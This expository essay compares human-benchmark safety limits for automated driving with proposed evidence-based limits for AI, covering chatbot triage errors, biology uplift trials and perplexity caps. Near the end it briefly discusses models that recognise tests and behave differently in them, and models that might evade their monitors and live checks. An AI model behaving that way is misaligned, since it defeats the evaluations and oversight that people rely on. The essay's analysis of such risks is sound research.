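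*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested whether the model drives like a careful human. The researchers reconstructed 38 near-crashes from a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers in their everyday driving. In each case, another car cut in and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers removed the volunteer's braking from the simulation and let a driver model take over.

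They also tested the regulation's second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, which predicts whether the two cars' paths will meet and brakes in proportion to the threat.

| Result | First model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Near-crashes in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the volunteer | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Without braking, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash, so the first model failed to prevent one in eight of those.

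The researchers selected events that ended without a crash, which favours the volunteers in the comparison. But only three of the 685 events they started from were crashes, so this probably made little difference. Two-thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group drove about as safely as average or somewhat worse. A model of a careful driver should therefore have braked before the volunteers did.

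The first model was slow because its reaction starts only after the other car has strayed 0.375 m, and then takes 1.15 seconds however fast the car is moving sideways. All three crashes involved a car that moved across quickly. This is a particular problem for the regulation, because a quick cut-in may not provide the 0.72 seconds of visible movement that the formula requires. In the example above, the formula would stop applying at a sideways speed of about 1.6 m/s. The original regulation then relies on what a careful human could do, but the first model is least convincing for these quick cut-ins.

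The Fuzzy Safety Model has the opposite fault of sometimes braking too early. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the volunteer, and in one it reacted to a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues warn that such a model may avoid a crash only because it had already slowed for a harmless wobble. The crash would then count as preventable even if no careful human could have avoided it. This error is the safer one for a benchmark, but it could hold a system to a higher standard than the regulation sets.

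The choice of model matters even more in real crashes. Solin (2025), in *Assessing the crash avoidance potential of cut-in crashes*, ran both models on crashes reconstructed from Volvo Cars' accident database. One model avoided 38.5 per cent of the frontal crashes and the other avoided 81.8 per cent. The higher figure is presumably for the Fuzzy Safety Model, which brakes earlier. An idealised model, which reacted sooner and braked harder than any real car can, avoided all of them.

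Under the regulation, "guidance can be taken" from either model, so an authority could class fewer than two-fifths of these crashes as preventable, or more than four-fifths, and still comply.

### Assumptions in place of a driver

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS turns a driver's legal duty of care into rules instead of simulating a human's reactions. The rules include keeping a safe distance, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor. RSS plans for the worst that other road users might reasonably do, because a car that prepared for the worst they could conceivably do would never move.

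The safe distance behind another car is:

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho+\frac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}$$

The rear car travels at *v<sub>r</sub>* and the front car at *v<sub>f</sub>*. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at *b<sub>f</sub>*, the hardest braking anyone can reasonably expect. It also assumes that the rear car accelerates at *a* during its response time ρ, then brakes at *b<sub>r</sub>* or harder.

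Suppose both cars are travelling at 60 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s² and *b<sub>f</sub>* = 8 m/s². If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², the safe distance is about 17 m. At 4 m/s², it is about 30 m. UN Regulation No. 157 requires 26.7 m for a passenger car at this speed, so RSS can be looser or stricter than the regulation, depending on how hard the rear car is assumed to brake.

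RSS has the advantage that anyone can see these assumptions and argue about them. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, builds on the same idea. It lists the kinds of assumption a safety model has to make about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, but does not set their values. Two companies can therefore follow the standard and still keep very different following distances.

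### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, wrote in *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) that there was not yet a universally accepted way to evaluate automated driving. Its own benchmark is a simulated human driver who is never impaired and always watches the conflict. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues fitted this model to recordings of ordinary driving and compared it with Waymo's system in situations where another road user creates the danger and only urgent action can avoid a crash.

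The first UN model uses one reaction time for every situation, but Waymo's doesn't. According to The Robot Report, Waymo thinks models that ignore urgency predict too slow a response when a conflict develops quickly, and too fast a response when it develops slowly. The results of Olleja and colleagues support the first claim. But neither they nor Solin tested Waymo's model, so their results can't show whether it is stricter than the UN's.

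Careful driving also involves more than reacting quickly. The Japanese carmakers' framework, citing Waymo researchers, distinguishes between responding to a danger and creating one. However fast a system can brake, it has to leave other drivers enough room when it changes lanes. UN Regulation No. 157 therefore says that an ordinary lane change should not make an approaching driver brake harder than 3 m/s². This limit is based on the system's effect on other people, so it doesn't require a model of how well a human would have driven in its place.

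### Is a careful human the right standard?

The newsletter article *Ten Times Safer*, from Changing Lanes, argues that the standard is too low because human driving killed more than 40,000 people in the United States in 2023. It calls for automated driving to be ten times safer overall, and no worse than human driving in any set of conditions.

The death toll is weaker evidence against the standard than it looks, because it includes crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers, whom the standard excludes. The regulation also demands more than the careful human driver achieves in some cases, such as the 9.5 m cut-in, and requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid. But the objection applies to the first UN model, which braked later than a group of mostly young, ordinary drivers.

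A tenfold improvement would also be hard to prove before a system is sold. The Japanese carmakers cite an estimate that demonstrating safety by driving alone would take about 11 billion miles, and the testing would have to restart whenever the system changed. If no deaths occurred, showing that a system has a tenth of the human death rate would take ten times as much driving as showing that it matches the human rate. Authorities can compare a system with a simulated driver now, but passing that check wouldn't show how many people the system will kill.

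Careful driving also differs between countries. Much of the first model comes from Japanese data, but Olleja and colleagues tested it on American drivers, and European authorities use it on roads whose crash rates vary by country. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) suggests adjusting the parameters of RSS to what each society expects. UN Regulation No. 157 already does something similar above 60 km/h, where it requires the system to keep the following distance set by the country's own rules.

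Local values make sense for following distance, because other drivers may cut in front of a car that leaves an unusually large gap. They are harder to defend for reaction time. A machine can brake just as quickly in a country where drivers react slowly, and people there are just as easily injured.

A more basic problem is that a human yardstick can miss mistakes that humans don't make. The model driver always sees the other car, but a real system may not. A car could brake faster than any human in every simulated cut-in and still hit a lorry that its sensors had missed. The Japanese framework lists such sensing failures separately, including radar signals that bounce off the road, raindrops that reflect a laser sensor's beam and camera images spoiled by glare.

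The original regulation deals with this partly by requiring other evidence. The manufacturer has to analyse how the system might misread its surroundings, and the authority tests how it responds to faults. The manufacturer must also show that the system won't increase risk compared with manual driving, either in total or in any relevant scenario. This still compares the system with humans, but it includes crashes from any cause, so an unfamiliar kind of mistake counts as much as a familiar one. However, authorities have to rely on an estimate of the risk, because the crashes that would test it haven't happened yet.

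### The UN's 2026 rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules consist of a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July as the date of entry into force, which would be much faster than the seven months UN Regulation No. 157 took.

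The new rules rest mainly on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, contrasts this with a single "bright-line performance metric". In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

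The careful human driver will probably remain a yardstick for automated driving. Changing Lanes describes this comparison as the dominant standard in automated vehicle governance, found in UN working documents and in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A manufacturer can use the comparison as evidence in a safety case, alongside sensor tests and results from the road.

The UN has thus left most of the risk assessment to manufacturers, as ISO/IEC allow committees to do. A safety case suits driverless cars better than one simulated cut-in would, because the cars have to cope with city streets, pedestrians and sensor faults that the lane keeping models leave out. But somebody still has to decide how much risk is reasonable, and that decision now depends more on the manufacturer's argument and the authority that reviews it. Authorities reviewing the same safety case might disagree, as the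 people who rated robot hazards for Malm and colleagues did. The duty to monitor and report on vehicles in service should at least give them crash data to support their arguments.

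## Building a limit for AI behaviour from evidence of harm

A limit on AI behaviour could start from an injury and end in a number, as the better robot limits do. The steps would be:

1. Choose a harm endpoint.
2. Find a measurable feature of behaviour that predicts it.
3. Measure how the two are related in people.
4. Decide whom to protect and what margin to leave.
5. Convert the result into a cost and a cost limit.
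6. Define a test.
7. Set a date for revision.

Health chatbots are a good place to try this, because doctors largely agree on which patients need urgent care. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how soon to see a clinician. Such a chatbot can fail by telling someone with an emergency to wait, an error doctors call under-triage.

The harm endpoint is death or lasting injury from delayed treatment. Under-triage is a proxy for this harm, because a patient who gets bad advice may still go to hospital or may recover at home. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* defines urgent under-triage as the share of urgent cases that the system assigns to a lower level of care, and counts under-triage of less urgent cases separately.

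*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed four studies of rule-based symptom checkers that real patients had used. In the Finnish study, the checker's advice was less urgent than a nurse's in 17.2 per cent of 877 assessments. Only 2.4 per cent were unsafe by the study's own definition, meaning that the nurse considered the case urgent and the checker suggested self-care or non-urgent care.

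### How often chatbots and people miss emergencies

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases. They varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a relative or friend played the symptoms down, which produced 960 answers. Three physicians decided the correct level of care. The chatbot recommended too low a level of care for 52 per cent of the emergencies in the main test, but these covered only two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). It missed none of the four textbook emergencies in a supplementary test.

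*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares newer chatbots on questions about breathing problems. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compares two chatbots with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British medical helpline.

The figures for people doing triage by telephone are older. *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* (Huibers, Smits and colleagues, 2011) pooled studies of real callers and studies in which researchers phoned pretending to have a dangerous condition.

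| Who gave the advice | Cases | Under-triaged or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Worsening asthma | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| ChatGPT Health | Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| ChatGPT Health | Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis, aortic dissection | 0 of 128 |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | High-risk breathing problems | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High-risk breathing problems | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Grok 4.1 | High-risk breathing problems | 11 of 50 (22%) |
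| NHS 111 online checker | Five emergencies | 1 of 5 |
| ChatGPT and Gemini | The same five emergencies | 0 of 5 each |
| People on the telephone | Real callers with urgent problems | about 11% |
| People on the telephone | Simulated high-risk callers | about 54% |

ChatGPT Health's rate of 52 per cent is nearly five times the human rate for real callers and about the same as the human rate for simulated callers. Researchers choose simulated cases because they are hard, so the second comparison is between more similar cases, though the studies defined safety differently. A regulator who required only that a chatbot be no worse than a person, as the rules for automated driving do, would first have to decide whether to use the human rate for real or simulated callers.

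The mix of conditions matters just as much. If each of the two conditions in the main test and the four textbook emergencies counts equally, ChatGPT Health's rate falls from 52 to 17 per cent without any change in the chatbot.

### From a missed emergency to an injury

The number of serious injuries *H* that under-triage causes in *N* conversations is roughly:

$$H=N\times q\times u\times f\times h$$

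Here *q* is the share of conversations that involve an emergency, and *u* is the share of those that the chatbot under-triages. Of the people it tells to wait, a share *f* delay treatment because of the advice, and a share *h* of those die or suffer lasting injury from the delay. Researchers can measure *u* with written cases, but they need data from real patients to measure *f* and *h*.

Alamoudi and colleagues found no study that followed patients over time or graded the severity of any harm. In a Dutch study, 60 per cent of users whose advice was too cautious intended to follow it. In an American study, 53 per cent of patients whom the tool rated as emergencies did not go to an emergency department within 48 hours. People therefore often ignore advice to seek care, although advice to wait is easier to follow.

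In the Finnish study, researchers reviewed the 21 most serious disagreements individually and found that none had compromised a patient's safety. This is reassuring, but 21 cases are too few to rule out a true rate of harm as high as 13 per cent.

No ethics board would let researchers tell randomly chosen asthma patients to stay at home. Researchers could instead link chat records to hospital records, with patients' consent, and compare people who went to hospital promptly with people who waited. Those who wait are probably less ill to begin with, so a simple comparison would make waiting look safer than it is. Researchers would have to match patients by their symptoms at the time of the chat.

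Until someone does this, the rest of the calculation can only be an illustration. This one assumes that 1 per cent of conversations involve an emergency, that half the people wrongly told to wait delay treatment, and that 2 per cent of those who delay die or suffer lasting injury. In a million conversations, a chatbot that under-triaged 52 per cent of emergencies would then cause 52 deaths or lasting injuries, and one that under-triaged 8 per cent would cause eight.

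Assume also that society would tolerate five such injuries per million conversations. Rearranging the formula gives the highest permitted rate of under-triage:

$$u_{\max}=\frac{R}{N\times q\times f\times h}$$

*R* is the tolerable number of injuries in *N* conversations. The table shows how the answer depends on *h*, with every other assumption unchanged.

| Assumed chance that delay causes serious injury | Highest permitted under-triage |
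|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% |
| 2% | 5% |
| 8% | 1.25% |

ChatGPT-5.5's 8 per cent would pass in the first row and fail in the other two. Another benchmark of written cases could not settle which row applies, because the missing evidence is about what happens to patients.

### Whom to protect, and what to charge for a mistake

A limit on the share of emergencies missed, averaged over all conditions, would protect stroke patients but not people with asthma. ChatGPT Health would meet a limit of 20 per cent across the six conditions while telling seven out of eight patients with asthma emergencies to see a doctor in a day or two. A separate limit for each condition would prevent this, much as ISO sets a separate force limit for each part of the body.

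Differences by race and sex need checking too. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and white patients, but their data could not rule out an under-triage rate up to 14 percentage points higher for Black patients.

The designer might then halve the 5 per cent limit to 2.5 per cent, as a margin for people who describe their symptoms badly. When the physicians accepted either going to hospital immediately or seeing a doctor within two days, ChatGPT Health recommended the doctor 73 per cent of the time. A designer who also wanted a margin in these borderline cases would make it recommend the hospital more often than the doctor.

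The designer can then set the cost of an answer to the number of serious injuries it is expected to cause. On the assumptions above, each under-triaged emergency has a cost of 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 serious injuries, and every other answer has a cost of zero. Because no answer has a negative cost, good advice about sunburn can't offset bad advice about asthma. The designer could also assign a higher cost to under-triaging conditions in which delay is more dangerous.

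At the 2.5 per cent limit, the average cost per conversation must not exceed 0.0000025. This figure applies only if one conversation in a hundred is an emergency. If half the training conversations were emergencies, the equivalent limit would be 50 times higher, so a developer who used the live figure in training would enforce a far stricter rule than intended.

A chatbot could meet any of these limits by sending everyone to hospital, so unnecessary referrals must also count against it. Suppose a serious injury counts as much as 1,000 unnecessary hospital visits. A missed emergency then counts as ten visits. If the chance of an emergency is *p*, sending the patient to hospital is the better choice when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above about 9 per cent. Doctors and patients can debate whether 9 per cent is sensible much more easily than they can debate a penalty weight.

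### The test and the revision date

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a chatbot misses fewer than 2.5 per cent of emergencies, a tester needs 119 independent cases with no misses. However, a good chatbot with a true miss rate of 1 per cent would fail this test about 70 per cent of the time. A larger test that allowed a few misses would fail good chatbots less often.

Independence is the difficult requirement to meet. ChatGPT Health's 128 correct answers on textbook emergencies would be enough to pass if they were independent, but they are variations on four conditions. Success on four conditions is compatible with the chatbot handling up to 53 per cent of kinds of emergency badly. The asthma results show that this is a real concern. A useful test therefore needs to cover many conditions instead of rewording a few.

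The cases must also include details that mislead the chatbot. When a relative or friend played down the symptoms, its advice changed in 13 per cent of borderline cases, up from 3 per cent, though most of the new advice was still acceptable. Laboratory results and other clinical findings improved accuracy overall but did not help with emergencies. In the asthma case, the chatbot mentioned a warning sign in the blood results and then explained it away.

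Ramaswamy and colleagues required a single choice from four levels of care, which makes scoring simple but excludes conditional advice such as "wait, but go at once if you can't finish a sentence". Real users also leave out symptoms. A sample of live conversations, which doctors review without knowing what the chatbot advised, would cover both.

The test should be repeated whenever the model changes. The limit can last longer, because the danger of untreated asthma doesn't change when OpenAI releases a new model. A committee might review the limit every two years, or sooner if hospital records gave a better estimate of *h*.

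### Existing attempts to use evidence of harm

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) built part of Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark from hospital injury reports, using AI to turn them into situations that a robot might face. The benchmark tests whether a model can judge which actions are undesirable. The highest rate of agreement with human judgement was 84.3 per cent, achieved with a set of written rules that the researchers also generated automatically.

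The hospital reports ground the benchmark in real accidents, unlike a circle on a simulated floor. But they record only the occasions when somebody got hurt. Thousands of people may have put a pan on the same stove without incident, so we can't work out from the reports how dangerous an action is. The score also measures agreement with people's opinions, as the annotator-based costs for language models do, so we can't infer from a score of 84.3 per cent how many injuries the other 15.7 per cent would cause.

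In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 participants to use a text chatbot or one of two voice chatbots for four weeks, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with it. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less with other people.

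The link between daily chatbot use and loneliness is not enough on its own to set a limit on use, because the researchers did not randomise how long people spent with the chatbot. Lonely people may talk to it more. Setting a limit requires a trial that assigns people different amounts of use and measures the effect of each, much as the Mainz machine raised the force step by step.

AI developers have already set numeric thresholds for trials that test whether a model helps people acquire biological weapons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes a trial in which novices wrote plans for acquiring such a weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that the risk would stay acceptable if the model raised scores by a factor of up to 2.8, and that a factor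 of five would add significant risk. Although the result was below the lower threshold, Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that they were needed.

These thresholds come from a model of how an attack might happen. No result on the test could have reached the upper one, because the control group scored 25 per cent and a perfect score would be only four times that.

A better written plan may also not lead to success in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus. Of those with access to language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. The models may still have helped with individual steps. The estimated improvement on a typical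 task was a factor of 1.4, but the data were compatible with factors from 0.7 to 2.6. Since hardly anyone finished, the trial is weak evidence about people with some training, and it tested models from mid-2025.

### A limit on capability

A developer could also limit what a model can do before anyone knows what harm it might cause. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a shared measure but don't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

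Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, and the measure depends on the probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>* it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next:

$$\text{log-perplexity}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

A lower log-perplexity is better. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.7 means the model does about as well as if it had to pick between two equally likely tokens each time. Researchers also call this quantity pretraining loss, because they measure it after the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning.

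OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed such limits earlier that month. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI's proposal in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomes shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) lists them: loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds, companies can make it look worse without weakening the model, and capping it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

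The first drawback shows up in OpenAI's own models. The losses and scores below come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), and the scores use Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

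A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. A safety limit needs an upper bound on capabilities. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

A cap might still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen 52 per cent as fast as at the frontier. If the same ratio held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The ratio might differ under a cap, because the companies would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

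Comparing different companies' models is also hard. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second seems to have reached Pachocki's window. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this difference.

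Deliberate distortion of a measurement is harder to remove. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity. An auditor would notice this, but might miss a subtler way of distorting the score.

### What connects perplexity to harm?

The argument for perplexity is that better prediction makes a model more capable, greater capability makes it more dangerous, and a more dangerous model does more harm unless safeguards improve. The first claim has some support, since lower loss has generally accompanied better performance. But Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's graph.

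Perplexity is only loosely related even to accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose two models answer the same ten questions, each with two possible answers. The first model gives every correct answer a probability of 0.6, so it gets all ten right, with a log-perplexity of 0.51. The second gives eight correct answers a probability of 0.95 and the other two a probability of 0.3, so it gets only eight right, but its log-perplexity is lower, at 0.28.

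For the other two links, nobody has published anything like a curve of harm against perplexity. According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki acknowledges this gap by listing "detachment from actionable evaluations" among the proposal's challenges. Perplexity is therefore less clearly connected to harm than the old teaching speed of 250 mm/s was. Nobody derived that speed from injuries either, but a faster arm demonstrably leaves less time to get out of the way.

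Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They think AI development should slow down now because alignment, security and society's preparations are all inadequate, so the exact level of the first limit matters little to them. If they are right, it is more important that companies accept the limit than that it is perfect. They also warn that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit held, and could advance very quickly once someone lifted or broke it.

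OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is close to a harm endpoint, and it suggests directly measuring how well people can monitor models. According to Faisal, Kaplan proposes this, along with tracking capability after all training is complete and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise argues that monitoring and AI's share of development work deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. A test of whether a model can evade its monitors is harder to standardise than a loss measurement, but a failure would show that the model can evade them.

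### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

Under-triage rates are harder to compare between studies than force measurements, because the rates depend on who wrote the test cases, while a newton is the same in every laboratory. A shared bank of cases and a fixed scoring procedure would make the rates easier to compare, but chatbot testers would still have no independent check on their results unless they followed patients to hospital. The two German pain studies had such a check in their force readings when they disagreed about pressure.

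Many harms from AI are too rare to detect in a laboratory. In the illustrative figures above, one chatbot causes eight serious injuries per million conversations and another causes five. A trial would need about 11 million conversations with each chatbot to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A company with millions of users could run a trial that large if it had access to health records, but no robot laboratory could.

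Scale doesn't help with harm that spreads through society, such as a gradual loss of social contact, because there may soon be no unaffected people to compare with. It doesn't help with a man-made epidemic either, because even one would be unacceptable. Engineers handle disasters by limiting the events that lead to them, such as how often a robot may fail to stop. The biology trials take the same approach, but the probability that someone who completes the laboratory tasks would go on to cause an epidemic is unknown.

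Researchers cannot ethically run the most informative experiments on AI, and the same was true of robots. Robot researchers stopped tests on people when the person felt pain, and used dummies and pig tissue to study harder impacts. In the biology trial, novices worked on tasks that stood in for dangerous ones. Such substitutes are only useful if they track the real harm closely. Pain usually comes before injury in the same person, but nobody has established a comparable sequence for emotional dependence on a chatbot.

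A chatbot can change between a study and its publication, whereas a robot arm may work unchanged for ten years. Separating the limit from the test solves much of this problem, because only the test has to keep up with new models. Models that recognise tests and behave differently in them remain a problem, and Pachocki expects this awareness to increase. Testers can draw their cases from real conversations and check live answers afterwards. This should work for triage, where a model has little to gain by behaving well only in tests. It is less convincing for a model trying to evade its monitors, which might evade the live checks too.

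### When a rule works better than a number

For some behaviour, there is no need to set a tolerable rate. In the ChatGPT Health study, a 27-year-old patient reported thinking about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when the patient described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when normal laboratory results were added. Across 14 cases of suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in only four, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had not identified a method than for patients who had.

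A rule that the banner must appear whenever someone reports suicidal thoughts would have exposed this at once. The rule doesn't require estimating how many deaths a missing banner causes, because showing the banner has almost no downside. The same reasoning supports a flat ban on instructions for making a pathogen, where the harm is too large to accept for the sake of convenience. Robot standards also contain such rules, including one to prevent contact with the eyes and larynx whenever reasonably practicable.

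Rules work best when the dangerous case is easy to recognise. Diabetic ketoacidosis is always an emergency, so a rule to send every patient with it to hospital would have corrected all five of ChatGPT Health's errors on it. Asthma is harder because the emergency depends on how the attack is developing, and a patient who can still speak in full sentences may be about to get much worse. A rule strict enough to catch every such patient would also send to hospital many who only needed their inhaler. Somebody has to decide how many missed emergencies are tolerable in these cases, and a numeric limit makes that decision visible.
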